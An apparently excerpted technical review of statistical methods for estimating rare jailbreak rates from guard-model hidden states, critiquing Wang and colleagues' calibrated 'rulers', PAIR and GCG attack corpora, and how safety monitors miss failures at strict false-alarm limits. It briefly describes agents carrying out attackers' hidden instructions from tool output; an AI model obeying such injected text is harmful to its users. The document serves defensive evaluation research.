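*Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts* (2020) describes the same formula, which Forman introduced to machine learning as "adjusted classify and count". The formula assumes prior probability shift, in which the failure rate may change but the distribution of scores within each class does not. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) stresses that the correction is valid only under this kind of shift. This assumption is strong, but weaker than assuming fixed precision, which fails as soon as the failure rate changes.

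#### A small error in the leakage ruins the estimate

The correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers when failures are rare. In the example, if the researcher measures the leakage as 0.0009 instead of 0.001, the estimated failure rate is five times too high. If they measure 0.0011, the estimate is −0.03%, which is impossible.

In a real-data example from *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026), 12 of 225 pregnant people, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. With no false positives in that group, the corrected estimate would have been almost 6%, and with two it would have been about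 −1%.

The variance of the corrected estimate has three parts, from the measured recall, the measured leakage and the share of inputs above the threshold. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) points out that it can be better to enlarge the studies of the test's accuracy than the main study. For the ruler in the example and a failure rate of 0.01%, Edwards and colleagues' formula gives the following sample sizes. Each is the number needed for a 10% error if the other two quantities are known exactly.

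| Quantity to measure | Sample needed for 10% error |
| --- | --- |
| Recall | 300 labelled failures |
| Benign leakage | 160 million labelled harmless inputs |
| Share of inputs above the threshold | 165 million unlabelled inputs |

Plain sampling would need only one million labelled inputs for the same precision. Subset simulation could reduce the number of unlabelled inputs, but not the number of harmless inputs needed to measure the leakage. That number would fall below a million only if the leakage were below about six in a million. The correction is therefore a useful check on a ruler with moderate leakage, but it can't make such a ruler efficient for measuring very rare failures.

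#### An upper bound needs only recall

Some decisions require only an upper limit on the failure rate. High-scoring failures can't outnumber high scores, so

P(failure) ≤ P(surrogate) / recall

In the example, the bound is 0.41%, which is 41 times the true rate but valid for any amount of leakage. The recall still has to apply to the new population, and the bound has to allow for sampling error in both quantities.

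#### Labelling a sample of the target traffic

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Rogan–Gladen correction with *prediction-powered inference*. Prediction-powered inference labels a random sample of the target population, measures the average difference between the automatic verdicts and the labels, and corrects the remaining verdicts by that amount. It doesn't assume that error rates measured elsewhere still apply. Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, it has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction when both use a labelled random sample of the target population.

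For rare failures, though, it saves very little labelling. By their formulas, even with unlimited unlabelled data, the best-tuned version reduces the number of labels needed by a share roughly equal to precision times recall. For the ruler in the example, the reduction is 0.6%. With no leakage, it would be 25%, because three quarters of the failures would still score below the threshold. The much larger savings expected from rulers therefore depend on taking error rates from a corpus rich in failures and assuming that they apply elsewhere.

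When a language model judges other models' answers, its error rates can depend on which model it is judging, so a calibration made on one model's answers may not hold for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, which is the denominator in the Rogan–Gladen correction. On biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge, this difference was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using one calibration for both models reversed which one appeared more accurate. A ruler built from a judge's hidden states could have the same problem.

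### The PAIR experiment

Wang and colleagues tested their calibration constant on the 40,320 jailbreak records described earlier, which cover 2,016 behaviours over 20 turns each. They built this set of behaviours by adding variants to about 200 from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote the PAIR-style attacks. As before, a response counts as a jailbreak if Llama-Guard-3-8B gives it an "unsafe" probability above 0.80.

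For a given turn, the reference failure rate is the share of the 2,016 responses that were jailbreaks, multiplied by η. This scaling makes the event rare without requiring rare data, but it assumes that ordinary queries add nothing to the failure rate. At η = 10⁻³, the reference rate is between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, and it would rise by 10⁻⁴ if the guard model gave one ordinary response in 10,000 a probability above 0.80.

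The reference also counts the benign behaviours as attacks. If nearly all the jailbreaks came from harmful behaviours, the success rate for harmful goals would be about twice the one Wang and colleagues use.

#### Results

With the threshold at the 75th percentile, estimates from PC1 differed from the reference by an average of 2.6% across five turns and values of η from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹. The largest error was 12%. Most of the tested values of η were 0.01 or higher, where leakage has much less effect. The ranking of the rulers excludes η = 10⁻⁴ because the small number of records made those results too noisy.

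The reference rates are uncertain by 27.9% on average, measured as half the width of a bootstrap interval, which is computed by repeatedly resampling the data. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the 2.6% as agreement within the uncertainty of the reference, not as recovery of the true rate.

The estimates agree with the reference more closely than accuracy alone would explain. If these are 95% intervals, a perfect estimate of the true rate would typically differ from the reference by about 11%. The average difference is 2.6%, which suggests that the estimates and the reference share much of their random error, as they would if both came from the same records.

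#### How much of the agreement is automatic

Wang and colleagues describe no split between the records they used for the calibration constant and those they used for the reference. If the records are the same, the formula forces much of the agreement. Suppose that N records contain F failures and A high scores. The constant is F/A and the surrogate probability is A/N, so the estimate is

(A/N) × (F/A) = F/N

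This equals the failure rate in the records, which is what the reference measures. The high scores cancel out, so even a ruler that scored responses at random would give the right answer.

The experiment is still a test of the rulers, because the simulated population differs from the labelled corpus. It includes a large harmless part, and a ruler that scores many harmless records above the threshold will overestimate the failure rate. Some rulers did fail badly, with average errors across the six families ranging from 2.6% to almost 4,000%. PC1's good result is evidence that few of the harmless records in the experiment scored above its threshold and that the simulation computed the surrogate probability accurately. It is little evidence on whether the constant would hold for new attacks, new behaviours or real users.

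The result also looks slightly better because Wang and colleagues chose PC1 at the 75th percentile from more than 20 combinations of ruler and threshold for having the lowest error against the same reference. Choosing and calibrating the ruler on some of the original 200 behaviours and measuring its error on the rest would be a stronger test. All variants of a behaviour would have to stay on the same side of the split, because near-copies on both sides would again make the agreement partly automatic.

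#### Agreement with the judge

The labels come from the guard model, so even a perfect ruler would reproduce the rate at which that model flags inputs as jailbreaks, including the guard model's mistakes. Finding the true rate would also require calibrating the guard model against human labels.

That second correction could be large. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language-model judge that checked AI agents handling transactions and found only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. At that recall, the Rogan–Gladen correction turns a reported defect rate of 10% into an estimated true rate of 29% to 56%. The paper calls this an illustration because it measured recall on patterns but the defect rate on individual turns. In another test the judge flagged nothing, and the paper concludes that a result of zero can't put an upper limit on the true rate without independent human labels.

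*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* would be the natural guide here, because it estimates a judge's recall and specificity from responses that people have also labelled.

 The paper, published in 2025, also criticizes existing evaluations for typically reporting a judge's raw rate with no confidence interval.

### Calibrating individual predictions

The calibration constant applies to a whole population, but researchers also calibrate scores for single inputs. If each score were the true probability that its input leads to failure, averaging the scores over all inputs would give the failure rate without the need for a threshold or calibration constant.

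*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict such probabilities from the first few tokens of a response. The target model continued each opening 16 times, and the share of unsafe continuations served as the training label. In one test on responses from Qwen3-8B, the mean squared error was 0.014 (a typical error of about 0.12), compared with 0.115 for the strongest earlier method. Some of the remaining error comes from using only 16 continuations. The predictions are accurate enough for stopping many unsafe responses early, but far too inaccurate for their average to reveal a failure rate of one in 10,000.

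#### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses labelled examples to set a threshold that limits how often predictions are wrong, without assuming that the scores are probabilities. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) applied it to linear probes that predict a model's behavior before the model writes anything. In their main experiments, they fitted the probes to Llama-3.1-8B's layer 18 hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

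They then took a separate set of labelled examples and found the lowest confidence level above which at least 90% of the probe's predictions were correct. On new prompts, the probe makes a prediction only if its confidence reaches that level. Otherwise the model writes its response as usual.

In one test, the probe predicted whether the model would refuse malicious and benign prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset. Its confidence was high enough to give a prediction on 83% of the prompts, and over 90% of those predictions were correct. On a harder task, predicting whether the model would follow a required JSON format, accuracy fell as low as 84%.

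The usual conformal guarantee requires the labelled examples and the new inputs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. Independent random samples from the same population are exchangeable. The guarantee applies to the probability, averaged over all inputs, that a set of possible answers contains the right one. Ashok and May's rule targets accuracy among only the confident predictions, so the guarantee doesn't quite cover it even when the data are exchangeable. If a threshold just reaches 90% accuracy on a finite sample, accuracy can easily fall below 90% on new data.

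They also trained and calibrated probes on some datasets and tested them on others, which breaks exchangeability. The probes replaced an average of 81% of the model's computation, up from 65%, but the accuracy of the final answers fell by 2.3 percentage points, compared with no average loss on familiar datasets. The confidence threshold was evidently too permissive for the new data.

High average accuracy is also weak evidence that a probe detects rare failures. If one input in 10,000 fails, a probe that always predicts "no failure" is 99.99% accurate but detects no failures. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) avoids this problem by calibrating only on failures. In its example of a robot that may spill a bottle, it uses trajectories that ended in a spill to decide when a backup controller should take over.

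The same approach could guarantee a ruler's recall. With 100 labelled failures and a target recall of 90%, the researcher would set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score, so that 91 of the failures reach it. If a new failure is exchangeable with the labelled ones, it would then score at or above the threshold with a probability of at least 90%, averaged over possible calibration samples. Many more harmless inputs would probably score above this threshold than above the 75th percentile. The guarantee also wouldn't cover an attacker who looks for jailbreaks with low scores, because those failures would come from a different distribution than the labelled ones.

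## Why good class separation does not make a good ruler

Choosing the ruler that best separates failures from harmless inputs can lead to poor estimates of failure probability. Wang and colleagues compared six families of rulers on the guard model's hidden states, and the ruler with the best separation was one of the worst. Its failure probabilities differed from the reference by 115% on average, while those from a ruler with weaker separation differed by only 2.6%.

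### Six rulers on the same hidden states

One common measure of separation is *Cohen's d*, the gap between the two classes' average scores in units of their spread:

d = (m_b − m_g) / s

Here m_b and m_g are the average scores of the failures and the harmless records, and s is the standard deviation of the scores within the classes. If both classes' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a random failure outscores a random harmless record 50% of the time at d = 0, 76% at d = 1 and 92% at d = 2.

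The table compares each ruler's d with the error of its estimates relative to the reference jailbreak rate. The errors cover five attack turns and four values of η from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹, with each family at its best threshold.

| Ruler | Mean error | Worst error | Cohen's d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PC1 | 2.6% | 12% | 1.51 |
| Mean difference | 2.8% | 12% | 1.53 |
| Fisher's discriminant | 17% | 124% | 1.62 |
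| Mahalanobis distance from failures | 57% | 96% | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression | 115% | 1,994% | 1.73 |
| Centroid rotated 90° | 3,996% | 22,510% | 0.20 |

Logistic regression has the highest d, but its worst estimate was about 21 times the reference. Among the four rulers that separate the classes, ranking by d nearly reverses the ranking by accuracy. Choosing a ruler by d also favours methods designed to make d large. For example, Fisher's discriminant is, apart from the small constant λ, the direction that maximizes d on the data used to fit it.

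The PC1 and mean-difference rulers differ too little to matter, because the reference rates are uncertain by about 28%. The gap between these two and the other rulers is much harder to attribute to noise.

### A few harmless records are enough

Cohen's d averages over all records, so it barely changes when a few harmless ones get high scores. Suppose the harmless scores have a mean of 0, the failures have a mean of 1.73, both have a standard deviation of 1, and no harmless record exceeds the threshold. If one harmless record in 1,000 moves from 0 to 3, above the threshold, d falls from 1.73 to 1.72. But if attackers send one query in 1,000 and 5% of their queries exceed the threshold, the same change raises the estimated failure probability from its correct value to about 21 times that.

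Probes with the same d can also have very different amounts of leakage. If PC1's scores had followed bell curves with equal spread, about 1.4% of harmless records would have exceeded its threshold, and its estimates at η = 10⁻³ would have been hundreds of times too high. Its actual error never exceeded 12%, so the harmless scores must have stopped well short of the threshold.

The bias formula gives a rough estimate of how many harmless records it took to ruin the logistic-regression ruler. Suppose that leakage caused the worst error and that it occurred at η = 10⁻³, where leakage matters most. Harmless queries must then have exceeded the threshold about 2% as often as attacks did. This ruler worked best with the threshold at the 95th percentile, which only 5% of successful attacks exceeded. If between 5% and 25% of attacks succeed and failed attacks score low, then between 50 and 250 in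 a million harmless queries exceeded the threshold, which is between one and five of the corpus's 20,560 benign records.

The average error of 115% may come almost entirely from the same few records. According to the formula, a given leak causes about 10 times less error at η = 0.01 than at η = 0.001, and about 110 times less at η = 0.1. On that basis, one bad turn accounts for nearly all of the total, and the average error on the other four turns was about 3%. Logistic regression may have been nearly as accurate as PC1 most of the time.

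Logistic regression can easily predict such records poorly, because it fits the weights to predict the labels well over the whole corpus, and one badly mispredicted record among 40,320 adds very little to the average loss.

A stronger penalty on large weights might also have brought Wang and colleagues' logistic-regression ruler close to their mean-difference ruler, which had an average error of 2.8%. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) fitted logistic-regression probes to harmful requests and found that, with 100 examples per class and a strong enough penalty, the fitted direction was practically identical to the mean difference (a cosine similarity of at least 0.999).

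But their result is not a general reason to prefer the mean difference. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour*, a learned direction ranked requests better than the mean difference at the same layer (AUROC 0.806 versus 0.741).

#### The same problem in monitors

AUROC has the same weakness as Cohen's d because it averages over all pairs of failures and harmless inputs. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that had to keep false alarms below a fixed limit. One monitor, which combined activations with the words of the input, detected high-stakes inputs with an AUROC of 0.957, but it detected only 64% of them when the threshold was chosen to keep false alarms below 5%.

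In another test, AI agents received a tool's output containing an attacker's hidden instruction, and the monitor then predicted whether they would carry it out. It had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts, but at the 5% false-alarm limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once. Part of this gap arises because Gao counted false alarms by case. Each case could include up to ten attempts, and an alarm on any safe attempt made the whole case a false alarm, so the threshold had to be stricter than a 5% limit on single attempts would require.

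Gao also trained a refusal monitor specifically for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% false-alarm limit rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. In a version trained for the 5% limit, detection fell from the original's 72% to 57%. The successful version was exploratory, since Gao had already seen the test results. These experiments are good evidence that average separation and performance at a strict threshold can move in opposite directions, but they don't establish a reliable way to improve strict-threshold performance.

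Estimating rare failures makes this problem much harder. At η = 10⁻³, a ruler's leakage can be at most a few in a million, which is thousands of times stricter than a 5% limit on false alarms.

### Why the Mahalanobis distance failed

The Mahalanobis distance from failures was among the five best rulers on handwritten digits. On jailbreaks, it hardly separated the classes, with d ranging from −0.14 to 0.19 across the five turns.

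Wang and colleagues trace this to dimensions in which the hidden states barely vary. Once the axes are rotated to make the dimensions uncorrelated, the squared distance is a sum with one term per dimension. Each term is the squared deviation from the average failure, multiplied by a weight of one divided by the variance. In 56 of the 64 dimensions, the variance was so small that the weight was largely determined by a minimum of 10⁻⁵, added to keep the calculation stable. Those weights reached about 100,000, compared with about 60 in the informative dimensions.

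A deviation of 0.01 in one of the noise dimensions therefore adds

0.01² × 100,000 = 10

to the squared distance, while a deviation of 0.3 in an informative dimension adds

0.3² × 60 = 5.4

The vectors all have length 1, so a difference of 0.3 is large and a difference of 0.01 is tiny, but the tiny difference counts almost twice as much. There are also seven times as many noise dimensions as informative ones.

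The ruler wrongly gave its highest scores mostly to responses that the guard model had given an "unsafe" probability between 0.42 and 0.77, below the 0.80 that defines a jailbreak. Wang and colleagues tried five other ways of weighting records to find the centre, including one that used only jailbreaks. None solved the problem, because all five changed the centre, and the excessive weights come from the covariance matrix.

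A ruler this poor could still produce estimates around 0.7 times the reference because the estimate depends on how many records exceed the threshold, not which ones. Wang and colleagues call the 0.7 a coincidence of counts. This dependence on counts also explains how a ruler with no class separation could have a lower average error than logistic regression. A larger population doesn't correct for a poor ruler, and even PC1's error stopped falling once the population reached about 50,000.

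#### Where the distance works

Wang and colleagues chose the Mahalanobis distance partly because it had worked well on image classifiers. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) used it to detect images unlike those in a classifier's training set. The paper tested a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. When both methods accepted 95% of familiar images, the Mahalanobis method detected 90.9% of unfamiliar images from a collection of scenes, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method.

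Three conditions helped. First, the networks had learned to classify images, which had pulled each class into its own cluster. Second, Lee and colleagues could model the clusters as bell-shaped clouds with different centres but the same covariance, an assumption closely related to how such classifiers compute their outputs. Third, unfamiliar images can lie in any direction from the familiar ones, so a measure that ignores direction is suitable for detecting them, but not for use as a ruler.

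Even under these conditions, the distance at the final layer detected only 54.5% of the unfamiliar images in a test on images of house numbers. Detection rose to 96.4% when Lee and colleagues combined distances from several layers and slightly altered each image before measuring it.

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar noise problem in an image classifier when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones. The 120 dimensions with the most variance separated the two groups well, but the remaining dimensions added about the same amount to the distance for both groups. This obscured the difference and left the AUROC at 75%. Subtracting each image's distance to a single cloud fitted to all the training data cancelled most of the uninformative part and raised the AUROC to 81%.

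Training on labels usually helped more. Fine-tuning a pretrained vision transformer on the familiar classes raised the plain distance's AUROC from 67% to 94%, but on DNA sequences fine-tuning raised it only from 48% to 56%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes variation unrelated to the classes. This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that their hidden states came from a network that wasn't trained to form a bell-shaped cloud for each class.

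*Mahalanobis++* (2025) improves the distance by rescaling all vectors to the same length, but the jailbreak vectors already had length 1, so differences in length are unlikely to be the cause of the jailbreak ruler's problem. Another possible fix is to drop the 56 noise dimensions before computing the distance. This would discard any useful signal they contain, and *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) warns that distance scores can fail when the groups differ mainly in directions with little variance. PC1's success suggests that much of the difference between jailbreaks and other responses lies in a high-variance direction. Dropping the noise dimensions would therefore probably lose little, but the distance would still ignore direction.

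### Choosing a ruler by KL divergence

Wang and colleagues propose a different way to choose a ruler when nobody knows the true failure rate. They compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the harmless scores to the failure scores:

KL(good‖bad) = Σ p_g(s) ln(p_g(s) / p_b(s))

The sum runs over ranges of scores, and p_g(s) and p_b(s) are the shares of harmless records and of failures that fall in each range. The result is zero if the two distributions are the same and large if most harmless records have scores that few failures have. Swapping the two classes gives a different number.

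They calculated this for each turn of the attack and used the lowest value. They then ranked the six rulers by KL and by accuracy, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the results for this measure and some of the 13 others they tried.

| Measure of separation | Value used across turns | Correlation with accuracy |
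| --- | --- | --- |
| KL(good‖bad) | Worst | 0.83 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | Worst | 0.71 |
| KL(good‖bad) | Average | 0.66 |
| Cohen's d | Average | 0.09 |
| AUROC | Average | 0.09 |
| Wasserstein-1 distance | Average | 0.03 |

Six rulers are too few to establish a correlation. The exact two-sided p-value is 0.058, and a bootstrap over the rulers gives a 95% interval from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues call the result preliminary and put more weight on the correlation staying at or above 0.70 when they leave out any one ruler. But they selected this measure from 14. If the 14 were independent and unrelated to accuracy, the chance of at least one correlating this strongly in the right direction would be about one in three. The real chance is lower because the measures overlap, but a p-value calculated only for the selected measure doesn't account for the selection.

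The correlation also depends on a few close or fragile results. It would have been 0.77 if the mean difference had been slightly more accurate than PC1, and 1 if logistic regression had avoided its one very bad estimate and finished third. Logistic regression ranks above both Fisher's discriminant and the Mahalanobis distance on the KL, although its average error was larger than either's. Wang and colleagues describe the KL as monotone in the error, but in these figures it is not.

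They attribute the KL's success to its asymmetry, since leakage goes only from the harmless side to the failure side. The comparison doesn't isolate that property, because the measures that did badly averaged over turns, while the KL used the worst turn. The Bhattacharyya distance, which is symmetric, reached 0.71 when it also used the worst turn, and the KL fell to 0.66 with an average. Using the worst turn may therefore matter as much as the direction of the KL.

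#### A test with two bins

A small calculation, not part of Wang and colleagues' paper, tests whether the KL responds to leakage. Suppose scores fall into two bins, low and high, and the surrogate event is a high score. At first, 5% of failures score low and 95% score high, while every harmless input scores low. One attack in ten succeeds and failed attacks score low, so 9.5% of attack queries score high. The table shows the results at η = 10⁻³ as one share changes at a time.

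| Harmless inputs that score high | Failures that score low | KL(good‖bad) | Estimate divided by true rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 2.996 | 1.0 |
| 0.01% | 5% | 2.994 | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2.985 | 11.5 |
| 0 | 20% | 1.609 | 1.0 |

Moving 0.1% of harmless inputs into the high bin lowers the KL by less than half a percent but raises the bias from zero to more than ten times the true rate. Moving more failures into the low bin cuts the KL almost in half without causing any bias, because the calibration constant corrects for lower recall.

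The KL weights each bin by its share of harmless inputs. Almost all harmless inputs are in the low bin, so the KL depends mostly on how few failures are there. A leak into the high bin gets a weight of only 0.001. The KL therefore mainly measures missed failures, even though Wang and colleagues chose it to detect leakage.

Swapping the classes makes the KL divergence much more sensitive to leakage. KL(bad‖good) falls from 8.55 to 6.36 when leakage rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. With no leakage it is infinite, so its value for a good ruler would depend on how a researcher handles bins with no harmless records.

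The KL may still have ranked the six rulers well because rulers that keep failures away from typical harmless scores may also tend to leak less. The example changes one share at a time, whereas real rulers differ in many ways at once, so the two properties could occur together. There is little reason to expect this for every set of hidden states.

### What a selector would have to measure

A selector should compare the share of ordinary queries above the threshold with the share of attack queries above it, because this ratio causes the error. The choice of ruler also depends on how common attacks are (η), since the same ruler can be good enough at η = 0.1 and useless at η = 10⁻⁴. A single measure of separation can't account for either the threshold or η.

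The harmless examples also have to resemble ordinary traffic. In the jailbreak corpus, the records that don't count as failures include failed attacks, which may score differently from ordinary users' queries.

The simplest check is to count the harmless records above the threshold and calculate an upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate. This would be a useful first step, since just one to five such records could explain logistic regression's worst result. But it can't confirm that a ruler is good without far more data. Gao shows that certifying a false-alarm rate of 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. One test had only 23, so no threshold qualified.

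The required number of independent queries is roughly three divided by the rate, even if none of them exceeds the threshold. For a limit of one to six in a million, that is between 500,000 and 3 million queries, and the corpus has only 1,028 benign conversations.

Measuring leakage this precisely would therefore take about as much work as estimating the failure rate by plain sampling. But researchers could reuse the measurement for different values of η and different kinds of attack, as long as the ruler, the threshold and the ordinary traffic stayed the same.

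## Moving a calibrated ruler to a different attack corpus

Attackers keep finding new ways to jailbreak models, so a ruler is much more useful if it works on attacks that weren't used to build it. Researchers moving a ruler to a new corpus can reuse its direction, its threshold and its calibration constant, but each remains valid only if something different is the same in both corpora.

- The direction carries over if failures in the new corpus still tend to score higher than harmless inputs. If every score fell by 1, the order would be the same.
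- The threshold carries over if the scores don't slide up or down. If every score fell by 1, fewer failures would exceed a fixed threshold, so recall would fall.
- The calibration constant, precision divided by recall, carries over if there are as many failures per high score in the new corpus as in the old one. In practice, both precision and recall have to stay the same.

### Label shift, covariate shift and concept shift

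Whether these conditions hold depends on how the new corpus differs from the old one. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) distinguishes three main kinds of difference. Label shift (also called prior probability shift) changes the failure rate but not what failures and harmless inputs look like. Covariate shift changes the mix of inputs but not how likely any given input is to be a failure. Concept shift changes that likelihood, for example when a developer revises its definition of harmful content.

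| Shift | Direction | Threshold | Calibration constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label shift | Survives | Survives | Breaks if harmless inputs score above the threshold |
| Covariate shift | May break | May break | Usually breaks |
| Concept shift | May break | May break | Usually breaks |

Covariate shift can invalidate a ruler's calibration even though each hidden state keeps its chance of being a failure, because the ruler gives the same score to many different hidden states. Suppose that detailed instructions and violent stories both score 2, and that 90% of the instructions are failures but only 10% of the stories are. With equal numbers of each, half of the texts that score 2 are failures. If a new attack style produces nine stories for every set of instructions, only 18% of them are failures. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) warns more generally that, after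 covariate shift, simplifying the inputs can destroy the property that made the old calibration valid.

There are good corrections for label shift. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compares five estimators in a simulation where the labelled and test data have different success rates but the judge behaves the same on both. Only the Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses the judge's recall and false-positive rate, stays unbiased. Prediction-powered inference is biased if its labels come from the old population, because it reuses that population's difference between the true rate and the judge's rate. The calibration constant reuses the ratio of those rates, which also changes with the failure rate unless leakage is negligible.

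Other shifts are harder to correct. González and colleagues tested six estimation methods and found that none was robust to every kind of shift they simulated. They also note that it is hard in practice to verify the key assumption for label shift, which is that each class looks the same in both corpora.

### From PAIR-style to GCG-style attacks

Wang and colleagues moved two of their rulers, PC1 and the mean difference, from PAIR-style conversations to a corpus of GCG-style attacks, which append a string of characters to the request. They kept the same guard model and 0.80 cut-off, so the definition of failure did not change. The rulers score the response, so the appended strings affect the scores only through what the target model writes.

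They kept each ruler's direction and threshold (the 75th percentile of PAIR jailbreak scores). They then estimated the jailbreak rate twice, once with the constant from the PAIR corpus and once with a constant refitted on labelled GCG data. In the simulated population, 7.6% of attacks succeed, so the target rate is 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ when one query in 1,000 is an attack (η = 10⁻³) and 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ when one in 10,000 is. The table gives each estimate as a multiple of the target.

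| η | Samples per level and rounds | Ruler | Old constant | Refitted constant | Old divided by refitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³ | 20,000 × 20 | PC1 | 0.58 | 1.03 | 0.56 |
| 10⁻³ | 20,000 × 20 | Mean difference | 0.62 | 1.04 | 0.60 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 × 20 | PC1 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 × 20 | Mean difference | 0.68 | 1.14 | 0.60 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 200,000 × 60 | PC1 | 0.60 | 1.07 | 0.56 |
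| 10⁻⁴ | 200,000 × 60 | Mean difference | 0.61 | 1.02 | 0.60 |

The last column, calculated from the published estimates, is constant for each ruler. Each estimate in a row is the same simulated share of high scores multiplied by a constant, so the two estimates differ only because their constants differ.

A fall in recall would produce a gap of this size. Suppose that 10,000 attacks succeed and no harmless input scores above the threshold. If recall is 0.25, 2,500 of the successful attacks score above the threshold, and the correct constant to multiply that count by is 4. If recall on a new kind of attack is 0.15, only 1,500 score above it, and the old constant gives an estimate of 6,000, or 60% of the true number.

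The larger budget at η = 10⁻⁴ reduced the noise but not the error from the old constant. The 95% interval for the refitted PC1 estimate narrowed from about ±47% to ±11%, and the estimate fell from 1.45 to 1.07 times the target. The estimate with the old constant moved further from the target, falling from 0.81 to 0.60 times its value. The run with the smaller budget had by chance overestimated the share of high scores, which hid part of the error in the constant.

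#### The threshold probably slid

Wang and colleagues conclude that directions and percentile thresholds may transfer between attack styles, but that the constant has to be refitted. The change in the constant is also evidence about whether the threshold transfers. For PC1, the GCG constant was 1.79 times the PAIR constant. The threshold was set at the 75th percentile of PAIR jailbreak scores, so recall on PAIR jailbreaks was 0.25. If precision was the same on GCG, recall on GCG jailbreaks was only about 0.14, which would put the threshold at about the 86th percentile of GCG jailbreak scores.

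Recall could have stayed at 0.25 if precision had risen by a factor of 1.79 instead. That would require a precision of 56% or less on the PAIR corpus. Wang and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately for either corpus, so we can't rule this out.

Label shift alone is an unlikely explanation. Under label shift, precision can't rise by a larger factor than the odds of failure. PAIR attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, depending on the turn, and GCG attacks 7.6% of the time, so the odds rose by a factor of at most 1.56 from PAIR to GCG. Unless sampling error accounts for the rest of the rise in precision, the scores of jailbreaks or of failed attacks must also have shifted. If recall fell to 0.14, the Rogan–Gladen correction would not have helped, because it would have used the old recall of 0.25 and given the same 56% of the true value.

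### What the refitted estimate tests

The most favourable evidence for transfer is that PC1, with its constant refitted, came within 2.93% of the target at η = 10⁻³. But refitting requires labelled GCG responses, and anyone with a representative set of those can count the jailbreaks directly. Wang and colleagues did this to set the target, which is η times the known success rate of 7.6%.

As in the PAIR experiment, the number of high scores cancels out, so with no leakage even a direction that did no better than chance would hit the target. The 2.93% error therefore measures leakage and sampling noise, and is almost no evidence that the direction still ranks jailbreaks above failed attacks.

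González and colleagues say that when the populations differ, any real method should beat the trivial baseline of reporting the labelled data's failure rate. Here the refitted ruler gives that same failure rate multiplied by η.

The leakage test is still informative, especially at η = 10⁻⁴. Suppose the harmless part of the simulated population came evenly from the 20,560 benign PAIR records, and only jailbreaks among the attacks scored above the PC1 threshold. A single benign record above the threshold would then have raised the estimate to almost 50 times the target. The highest estimate was 1.45 times the target, so probably no benign record exceeded the threshold. However, finding none among 20,560 doesn't rule out a leakage of about 150 in a million in ordinary traffic, which would make the estimate more than 100 times too high.

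The experiment is good evidence that the simulation still works on the new attack corpus and that the old constant is wrong by about 40%. It doesn't support an accuracy of 3%, since the 95% interval around that estimate is about ±18%.

#### Uncertainty missing from the intervals

The published intervals cover the noise in the simulated share of high scores but not the uncertainty in the refitted precision and recall. Wang and colleagues don't give the size of the GCG corpus, so we can't calculate that uncertainty. If the corpus contained 100 jailbreaks and recall was 0.14, the measured recall would have a relative standard error of about 25%. Including this error would widen the interval at η = 10⁻³ from ±18% to about ±52%.

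This error could cancel in the experiment if the same labelled responses set both the constant and the target, but it would not cancel for a new population of GCG attacks. There, the refitted ruler could easily be worse than counting jailbreaks in a random sample. Counting 100 jailbreaks in a sample of about 1,300 attacks gives the success rate with a relative error of 9.6%. Using the same sample to refit the ruler gives an error of 25%, even with unlimited unlabelled attacks, because the constant depends on the 14 or so jailbreaks that score above the threshold.

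*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives a general condition for when a corrected judge estimates the true rate better than counting directly from the same labels. According to its formula, a judge that is 99% accurate on both classes is better only if the true rate is between about 1% and 99%. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences between model answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

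### When a refitted ruler is worth its cost

Researchers can use a refitted ruler to track the failure rate in live traffic that they can't label in full. Suppose recall is 0.14 and leakage is negligible. If 14 queries in a million score above the threshold on Monday, the failure rate is 100 in a million. If 28 in a million do so on Friday, the rate has doubled to 200 in a million, and researchers can tell this without labeling any new queries.

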